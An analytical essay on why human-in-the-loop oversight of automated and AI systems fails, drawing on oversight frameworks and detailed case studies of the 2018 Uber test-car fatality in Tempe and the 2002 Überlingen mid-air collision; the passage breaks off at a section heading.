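# Why human-in-the-loop arrangements fail: wrong roles, unclear authority and reviewers who cannot judge the work

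## What a human check must do, and three ways it is set up wrongly

A human in the loop is a person who must contribute before an automated system's output takes effect. Examples are a claims handler who signs a computer's recommendation before the insurer sends it out and a programmer who clicks "allow" before a coding tool deletes a file. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, describes this kind of human review as the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes work, and European law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The arrangement is appealing because the organisation keeps the software it has bought and a named person answers for the result.

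Having a person in the loop does little to ensure effective oversight, though. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control while weakening their actual control. The reviewer (anyone whom an organisation assigns to check AI work) may lack the time, expertise, evidence or authority to change anything. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. That standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because outcomes must be better than they would have been without the reviewer. Someone who approves every output, however conscientiously, does not change the outcomes.

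### The chain from noticing to acting

A human check prevents harm only if the reviewer notices a fault, judges it correctly, has the authority to act on that judgement, and acts in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Its running example is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist sees that the software has flagged the wrong thing, decides that the mistake endangers the patient, overrides the output and corrects the report. To notice the mistake, the radiologist must receive the relevant information, pick it out and interpret it properly.

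All the links have to hold at once, so the chain is weaker than any one of them. If each link held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about two times in three.

The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 shows that automatic detection achieves little on its own. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the cathedral's alarm system detected the fire and sent the monitoring office a short message, "fire", with no exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job and working unsupervised. He phoned a guard, who had to climb for about six minutes to check the attic but took the wrong staircase and ended up in the attic of the building next door. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade, and the manager did not answer. French fire alarms do not call the brigade automatically because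 that would risk false callouts. Someone finally called more than 30 minutes after the first detection. People had been available throughout, but they lacked the information to locate the fire, and nobody on the spot felt entitled to call for help.

Where the chain describes a sequence of events, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the person. They argue that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

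- **Understanding.** The person knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is coming and which action would reduce it. The paper's term is "epistemic access".
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep removes this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Power to intervene.** The person's action really changes the outcome. A stop button that does not work gives no such power, and neither does an organisation that ignores whoever presses it.
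- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have the other three in full and use them to do damage.

Understanding supports the noticing and the judging, and power to intervene covers authority and timing. The chain presupposes the other two conditions. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they regard it as something that helps a person meet the conditions, not as a condition itself. It still helps to look at competence separately when working out what went wrong in a particular case. A reviewer may fail to understand because the screen hides the evidence or because they cannot read the evidence it shows, and a better screen fixes only the first problem. Sterz and colleagues derive the four conditions from conceptual analysis and deliberately leave open how much understanding or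 power is enough, so the conditions can be used as a checklist but not to calculate a score.

### Gates and switches

People often use "human in the loop" to describe someone who is not in the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by the person's causal role. When a human is in the loop, the process produces no effective output without that person's contribution. When a human is on the loop, the system runs without the person, who can correct or stop it. An approver, who permits single actions, is therefore in the loop, while a monitor, who watches continuously, is on the loop.

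The same person can be in the loop and on the loop within a few minutes. Baum and Laux imagine a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. For emergency braking the driver is effectively neither, since the car brakes faster than anyone could react, although the driver may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity in advance. Reading the logs once a week also counts as being on the loop, but it can only improve later decisions because the logged ones have already taken effect.

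When an approver walks away, the work stops, but when a monitor walks away, it continues and nobody sees any change. Approval gates would therefore be safer if approvers always looked at what they approved, but an approver under pressure can easily restart the work by clicking. Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but oversees nothing. A well-prepared monitor may protect people better than such an approver.

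They also worry about giving both jobs to one person, because someone whose own work depends on the process running is badly placed to criticise it. Where an organisation has nobody else, they suggest putting an independent person at another level, for instance to examine patterns across many decisions, or building the system to show the operator where an independent benchmark gives a different result.

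### How much the person can contribute

A person in the loop can be allowed to do different things. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, using the idea from computability theory of a program that can consult an outside source, in this case a human. They illustrate the arrangements with a car's route planner.

In "trivial monitoring", the driver enters a start and a destination, the planner presents one route, and the driver can only accept or reject it. In "endpoint action", the planner presents several routes, perhaps labelled fastest, most fuel-efficient and most reliable, and the driver picks one at the end. "Involved interaction" might start with the driver saying "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when, by what time, what the driver needs to bring and who else is coming, with each question depending on the earlier answers. It may then propose a route, a train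 because the traffic is bad, or a different day closer to the sibling's birthday.

The labels do not match the gate and the switch exactly. Chiodo and colleagues classify trivial monitoring as having a human on the loop. Under Baum and Laux's test, a human is clearly in the loop if a route takes effect only after the driver accepts it. Baum and Laux's reading is more useful for approvers because it separates whether the process needs the person from whether the person can contribute anything beyond yes or no. People tend to merge these questions, but many approvers have almost no power even though the process needs them.

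Each arrangement has its own weaknesses. A person who can only say "proceed" or "halt" may get bored, trust the machine too much, or lack the courage to halt anything. When the outcome depends on one decision at the end, a confusing display or too little time can cause a mistake that no later step will catch. Long exchanges tire people and blur their roles, and a large number of questions can be mistaken for real scrutiny.

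Chiodo and colleagues still prefer involved interaction. Each question shows the person a little of what the machine is doing and gives them a chance to object before the final output exists. Questions can also make an overwhelming choice manageable. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions can replace a single list of over a million entries. The drawback is that after a long exchange, nobody can easily tell whose contribution caused a bad result. Their case is theoretical, and they do not measure whether involved reviewers catch more faults.

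They also sort the ways in which human checks fail into five categories:

1. **The machine's components**, such as biased or erroneous outputs and inputs nobody expected.
2. **The process and workflow**, such as too little time to react, too little power, or unrealistic expectations of the person.
3. **The interface between human and machine**, such as incomplete outputs or insufficient training.
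4. **The human component**, such as fatigue, bias or a lack of courage.
5. **Outside circumstances**, such as unreasonable laws or a poor safety culture.

The categories came from ethics consultations that one team member held with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which the team then compared with the research literature. They describe what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In the consultations, developers repeatedly described problems as human error and therefore not their responsibility. Under these categories, much of that "human error" counts as a failure of the workflow or the interface, because somebody designed a job that the person could not do.

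### Role misassignment

Role misassignment means giving a person a checking task that people do badly, or one that does not fit the decision. The check then usually fails at the first step, noticing a problem.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account, concerns chemical plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. These include the hardest ones, which are watching for rare failures and taking over when one happens. Automating the easy parts of the job also removes the practice that kept the operator good at the hard parts.

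Watching is the more obvious problem. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This fall in detection of rare events as a person keeps watching is called vigilance decrement. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible". That is a little strong, since people may still detect some events, but declining attention is a poor foundation for a safety system. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had this kind of watching job.

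Taking over from an automated system is harder than it looks to system designers. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent months watching may now perform like the novice. This loss of ability in a task because a machine now does it is called deskilling. Bainbridge also noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. Someone who has to take over in a sudden emergency has no time to do this. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Buyers who automated to save on operators are unlikely to welcome that expense.

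Automation bias makes reviewers even worse at noticing errors. It is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, follows earlier work on automation in calling the first a commission error and the second an omission error. In electronic prescribing, a doctor who overlooks a dangerous dose because no alert appeared has made an omission error. Giving people more information may not cure the bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites experiments in which some participants followed wrong advice even though they had looked at all the information they needed to reject it.

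A check can also suit the decision badly even when the reviewer pays full attention. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* contrasts narrow tools with general-purpose AI. A narrow tool produces a score or a classification, with a known accuracy on a defined task, and the human decides whether it makes sense given everything else they know. General-purpose AI can do the analysis the human used to contribute, so checking it properly means redoing that analysis, which uses up the time saved. The paper concludes that these tools can deliver the automation they promise only to the extent that someone relaxes the oversight. That looks right where checking takes about as long as doing the work, but it is too sweeping as a general law because some work is much quicker to check than to produce.

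### Unclear boundary

A boundary is unclear when nobody has settled who decides, who may stop the system, or whose instruction prevails in a conflict. The reviewer then lacks clear authority to act, and often acts too late as well, because people who are unsure of their authority go and ask first, as the employee at Notre-Dame did.

Adding reviewers can make this worse. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process, and when they wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, they found that two people formally held the oversight role, so each could reasonably leave a doubtful case to the other.

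One person's duties can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also correct any unfairness in the software's ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite people the software ranks lower, the manager has no rule for deciding which instruction takes priority. Requiring reviewers to file a report after every override is meant to make them accountable. Sterz and colleagues point out that it may instead discourage them from overriding when they doubt they could explain themselves well, even though they have full authority on paper.

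### Limited reviewer competence

Reviewer competence is the ability to tell faulty work from sound work in the time and with the evidence available. A reviewer without enough of it misjudges the work, either approving a visible fault or rejecting something sound.

The definition includes time and evidence because a qualification alone does not guarantee good judgement. An expert with thirty seconds may judge worse than a trainee with an hour. Bainbridge pointed out that when an organisation brings in a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, it then relies on that same judgement to decide whether the computer got it right. The computer also works faster and weighs more factors than the operator can. She thought the operator could at most check, at a higher level, whether the decision looks acceptable. A wrong output can still look acceptable, especially when the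 system writes well. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation, especially from a language model, makes people less likely to work out an alternative reading of the case and more likely to accept the recommendation.

Putting people in the wrong role can, over time, produce reviewers who cannot judge the work. An organisation that moves its experts from doing the work to watching it has competent reviewers at first. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that organisations test the reviewer's power instead of assuming it, including whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

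### What a weak reviewer looks like in numbers

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, the framework psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. This gives two measures for testing a reviewer. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects.

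In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty. The reviewer flags 40% of the faulty outputs (the hit rate) and 5% of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate).

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

The review reduces the fault rate among outputs that take effect from 2% to about 1.3%. But only 8 of the reviewer's 57 rejections are right, about 14%, and the other 49 have each held up sound work. A colleague who accepted everything unread would make 20 mistakes, against this reviewer's 61, so an employer who scored the two on overall accuracy would rate the colleague higher.

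If the system improves so that the same 20 faults are spread over 10,000 outputs, an equally good reviewer still stops 8 of them but also rejects 499 sound outputs. Fewer than 2% of the rejections are now correct, and there are about 62 needless rejections for each fault stopped, up from about six. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fault does. If a fault does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless rejection, the review is worthwhile both before and after the improvement. If it does 20 times as much, the review is worthwhile only before.

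A reviewer who keeps hearing that the rejections were mistaken will probably become more reluctant to reject. Suppose the false-alarm rate falls to 1% and the hit rate to 20%. Now 16 of the 20 faults get through instead of 12, yet the reviewer appears to have improved, because the share of rejections that are correct more than doubles, to about 4%. Telling the reviewer to be stricter would mostly undo the change and bring the false alarms back. Catching more faults without rejecting more sound work takes better evidence, more time or more skill.

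The example is also too optimistic in holding the hit rate steady as faults become rarer. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. Sterz and colleagues add that it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work when a system is reliable. So the 40% hit rate would probably drop as the system improved.

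A human check can also fail when a person has to follow up a machine's alarm. In April 2025 two men brought firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground through an AI security scanner backed by manual checks. The scanner had flagged both men for an additional check, but nobody passed a metal-detecting wand over either of them. Early accounts blamed human error in the manual checks. Chiodo and colleagues suggest, but cannot show, that the guards may have grown tired and lost faith in the scanner after screening large crowds and getting repeated false alarms.

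## A driver assigned to watch: the Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by software that Uber was developing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software and to take over in an emergency, which made her a human on the loop.

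The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software calculated, where the operator was looking, and what Uber had decided in the months before the crash.

### The last six seconds

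The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. The car detected her with radar and with lidar, which measures distance using laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
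| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
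| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
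| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, either standing still or travelling along a neighbouring lane. Without the earlier positions, it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers had also not programmed the software to assume that people might cross away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only for someone it had kept classifying as a pedestrian while it measured their movement.

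Uber deliberately built in the delay at 1.2 seconds because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When an emergency called for hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over during that time. If braking within the software's limit (about 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity) could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. If not, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

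The design relied on the operator to act during the one-second wait, but the software gave her no signal when the wait began. The alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg, too late for anyone to react usefully, so the operator had to notice the emergency without help.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the driver that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. The same response time would have been too slow in the crash, even if the system had alerted her as soon as it detected any danger, 1.2 seconds before impact.

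### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped the car

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The investigators did not assume that a good driver would have seen Herzberg when the radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, because the car was coming out of a curve and drivers in a curve do not usually scan beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from where it hit her, and an operator who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond.

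The car's video makes the road look darker than it was. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found it considerably brighter than the recording. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The test shows that the street lighting was adequate, but it is weak evidence of how far away an unprepared driver would have seen Herzberg, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone. The estimate of two to four seconds is based on the road geometry and braking tests and does not depend on the 637-foot figure.

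### Why watching is harder than driving

Someone steering a car gets constant feedback, because when their attention lapses, the car drifts and they have to correct it. Someone monitoring the software gets no such feedback, because the car stays in its lane whether or not they are watching. Their inattention has no visible effect until the software makes a mistake that it does not correct. The operator had completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

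Norman Mackworth's classic experiment on watch-keeping, published in 1948, was prompted by the Royal Air Force's concern about radar operators who missed submarines on long patrols. Mackworth sat people in front of a blank dial for two hours. A pointer moved round it in small steps, one a second, and about twelve times in each half-hour it jumped a double step. The watchers had to press a key whenever this happened. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later ones. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. It is considerable for such a simple task, although the watchers still caught most of the double jumps.

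Later researchers studied people who supervise automated systems, in settings such as simulated industrial plants and air traffic control. They found poor monitoring, which is worse when the system rarely fails and milder when the task is simple. The NTSB uses their term for it, "automation complacency."

Watching the road in a test car is easier than watching Mackworth's dial in some ways and harder in others. A pedestrian in the road is far more conspicuous than a double jump of a pointer, and a driver has strong reasons not to miss one. The road also offers more to look at. But the double jumps came about every two and a half minutes, while a test operator might go many shifts without an emergency like this one. Mackworth's watchers also had only one thing to do, while Uber's operator had to watch the road and the software, hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and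 record unusual events on a tablet.

The dial experiment does not explain this crash very well. Mackworth's watchers missed signals while trying to watch, but the operator in Tempe was often not looking at the road. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes or so. On the first loop of the route, about 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where Herzberg later died. A television programme was already streaming on her phone account before she reached the public road, so her attention had not slowly worn out over a long watch.

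The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, since few people would look away for 26.5 seconds at 45 mph if they were steering, but the cabin video cannot show why she did. The laboratory research supports the broader claim that an operator who followed every rule would still have been an unreliable safeguard.

Uber gave the operator the wrong role. It relied on one person to notice problems, with very little to back her up, and she failed to do so. Her authority was clear, because she could disengage the software at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating. She had also completed a three-week training programme, and the investigators ruled out experience and knowledge of the system as factors.

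### What Uber had decided beforehand

When the operator began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and monitored the road. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and recorded anything of interest. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs, which allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet had made the recording simpler, and Uber said that one person could do both jobs. The operator started as a tagger and switched to training as a sole operator that October.

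The tablet made recording events easier, but the driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use it. Uber had also removed the only other person who might have seen Herzberg or told the driver to put her phone away. Social pressure is hard to measure, but streaming a programme is much more awkward next to a co-worker than alone.

Uber had also turned off the Volvo's built-in forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, whenever its own software was driving. It did so because the radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting braking commands. Uber's software did not fully replace what it had disabled, because unlike Volvo's system it would not brake to reduce the force of a collision.

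Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, with no help from the driver. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling at about 43 to 44 mph, around the top of the range for which Volvo specified pedestrian detection. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result when it tested the same model at the same speed on a closed course, using a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

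Uber could have discovered that its operators were not watching, because each car had a camera facing the driver's seat. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber could not document how often it made spot-checks. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. In the last quarter of 2017 she had received a performance reward, which Uber based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

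Nobody at the self-driving division was specifically assigned to check whether these decisions were safe in combination. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did the safety manager's job, without experience in safety management, so one person was responsible for both running the tests and judging whether they were safe.

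### Dividing the responsibility

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

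The board thus named the operator first, though most of the investigators' criticism concerned the company. The board exists to prevent accidents, and federal rules keep it from assigning blame or liability. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that the crash had been predictable except for its exact time and place. He used the word "complacency" for Uber's management as well as the operator, because the company had stopped putting a second person in the car while everything was going well.

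Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision on criminal charges to a neighbouring county. In a March letter, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the case. She gave no reasons for this conclusion, but she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the collision video probably did not show the scene accurately.

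Prosecutors then charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, but never charged Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (WSIU, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

Elish (2019) describes outcomes like this in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technology by absorbing the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, even though the operator had limited control over it. The operator then appears to be the faulty part instead of the technology.

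Her main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, and the operators made a bad decision based on misleading readings. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated systems could not recover from a stall. Headlines in both cases focused on human error. Elish notes that in Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver remained possible.

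Elish accepts that operators don't always take the blame. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Technicians could not have known that it had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects misplaced blame mainly immediately after highly publicised accidents. It also depends on what the operator could see and do. At Three Mile Island and on the Air France flight, the operators could see that something was wrong but lacked the information, authority or means to fix it.

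The case for holding Vasquez responsible is stronger than the case against the pilots or the plant operators, who were struggling to understand what was happening. Her training covered the phone ban, and Uber considered using a phone while operating a car grounds for dismissal. She had a working brake and a clear line of sight. The police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019), and the prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had only one job. In fact, the tablet had given her a second, though watching the road was clearly more important.

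What Vasquez was looking at remains in dispute. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The streaming records show that the programme was playing, but not that she was watching it. Before the drive, the cabin camera recorded her taking a phone out of a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. She kept looking at that area during the drive. She pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the two accounts. If her lawyers were right, she was still looking away from the road, but at a messaging program she used for work, which would have made Uber look worse.

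Elish's argument fits who was punished better than it fits how much control the operator had. Vasquez had enough control to prevent the death and did not use it, so blaming her isn't simply a mistake. But she had no say over the disabled brakes, the silent one-second wait or the empty passenger seat, and the people who did faced no criminal charges. Punishing her also did little to make the next test drive safer. Uber had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones, yet Vasquez was looking down in March 2018.

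### What changed and what the changes can show

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had made several changes that affected the operator's job, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting commands, so that the car's factory warning and automatic braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second wait, allowed its software to brake hard when that could only soften a collision, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. Of the remedies, automatic braking has the best support, from the Volvo simulation and the Thatcham test. Uber also found in its own simulation that the revised software would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.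 All three results concern one past crash, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of failure.

**Attention monitoring.** A new camera system sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. It would almost certainly have caught the 26.5-second look away, more than 20 minutes before the crash. It might not have interrupted the last one, which lasted about five seconds. Tracking a person's gaze also doesn't show whether the person is paying attention. Mackworth's watchers, for example, missed signals while facing the dial. The NTSB said only that the system, together with the second operator, "begins to address" the failures of oversight. It gave no measurements of how much operators' attention improved.

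**A second operator.** Uber again put two people in each car and gave the tablet to the one in the passenger seat, who also watched the road. The driver no longer had to handle the tablet while watching the road. Pennsylvania now asks companies that test above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a single operator enhanced training, and by late 2019 every company testing there used two people. But nobody had compared how many hazards one and two operators catch, so the case for a second operator rests on the expectation that one will catch what the other misses. That may not happen if both trust the software equally and stop watching.

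Uber had allowed operators to drive for up to ten hours. It now limits time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Laboratory findings that attention declines over time support shorter periods of monitoring. But the change would not have helped in Tempe, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

Uber also created a separate safety department and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 25 mph a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45. Because Uber made all these changes at once, on such a short and slow route, no one could tell from a good record afterwards which of them had worked.

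### Where the monitors sit now

Some robotaxi companies have since moved the monitor out of the driver's seat. When the NTSB published its findings, California already required continuous remote monitoring for tests of cars with nobody inside. Waymo explained in 2024 that its driverless taxis can send a question to a remote worker in confusing situations, such as an unclear road closure. The worker supplies information or suggests a path, but the software keeps control of the car. Tesla put an employee in the front passenger seat when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, and in January 2026 it said that it had begun some rides there without one.

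Answering a question suits people better than waiting for a rare failure, because the question prompts them to pay attention. A remote worker can also help many cars in turn, which makes the arrangement cheaper. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help. In Tempe the software did not detect any danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a remote worker to do anything.

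## Two authorities giving opposite orders: the Überlingen air collision, 2002

Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking partly because the car had no way to prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Airline pilots faced a similar conflict in 2002. An air traffic controller could order them to descend while a cockpit computer instructed them to climb, and the rules did not make clear which instruction took priority.

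On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The collision happened at almost 35,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, and killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both aircraft had descended, the Tupolev because its pilots obeyed the air traffic controller and the Boeing because its pilots obeyed their collision-avoidance computer. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, is the most detailed account and draws on the flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer.

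### How TCAS works

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, works independently of equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and altitude. Every second, it recalculates the time until each one will be closest. At cruising altitude, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" when 48 seconds remain. This is a traffic advisory, and pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. If the aircraft are still going to pass too close when 35 seconds remain, the pilots hear a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb".

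The TCAS computers on the two aircraft coordinate their resolution advisories, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". TCAS does not fly the aircraft, so a pilot has to disconnect the autopilot, begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, a stronger advisory requires 2,500 feet per minute.

Because TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft, it is dangerous for only one crew to comply. A pilot who descends after hearing "climb" is moving in the direction that TCAS has just given the other aircraft.

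### The last 50 seconds

Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles.

| Seconds before collision | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | Hear "traffic, traffic" | Hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Begins ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet | Instructor calls for a descent before the order ends | |
| 36 | Finishes the order | Push the nose down and hear "climb, climb" | Hear "descend, descend" |
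| 34 | | Descending | Disconnect the autopilot and start down |
| 29 | Repeats the order | Acknowledge it and keep descending | Descending |
| 22 | | Descending | Hear "increase descent" and comply |
| 19 | Places the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right; it is on the left | Search to the right | Descending |
| 13 | Dealing with a third aircraft | Descending | Report "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | Dealing with a third aircraft | Hear "increase climb" and keep descending | Descending |

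When the Tupolev's pilots heard the TCAS advisory to climb, they had already started a descent that the controller had ordered seconds earlier, so obeying TCAS would have meant reversing it. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The instructor in the right-hand seat answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and the controller's second order ended the discussion. The copilot objected again when TCAS issued "increase climb". The BFU thought that he was apparently the only one who judged that advisory correctly, but he had no authority over the aircraft. It was also unclear who commanded the Tupolev, because the airline's documents named the man in the left-hand seat as commander and the aviation ministry's named the instructor.

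Either authority would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first advisories would have separated them safely. The controller had left the Boeing at 36,000 feet. If it had stayed there, the Tupolev, which was at 34,890 feet when they collided, would have passed about 1,100 feet below. That estimate comes from subtracting the altitudes rather than from a simulation, but it suggests that mixing the two sets of instructions was more dangerous than following either one.

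### What the controller knew

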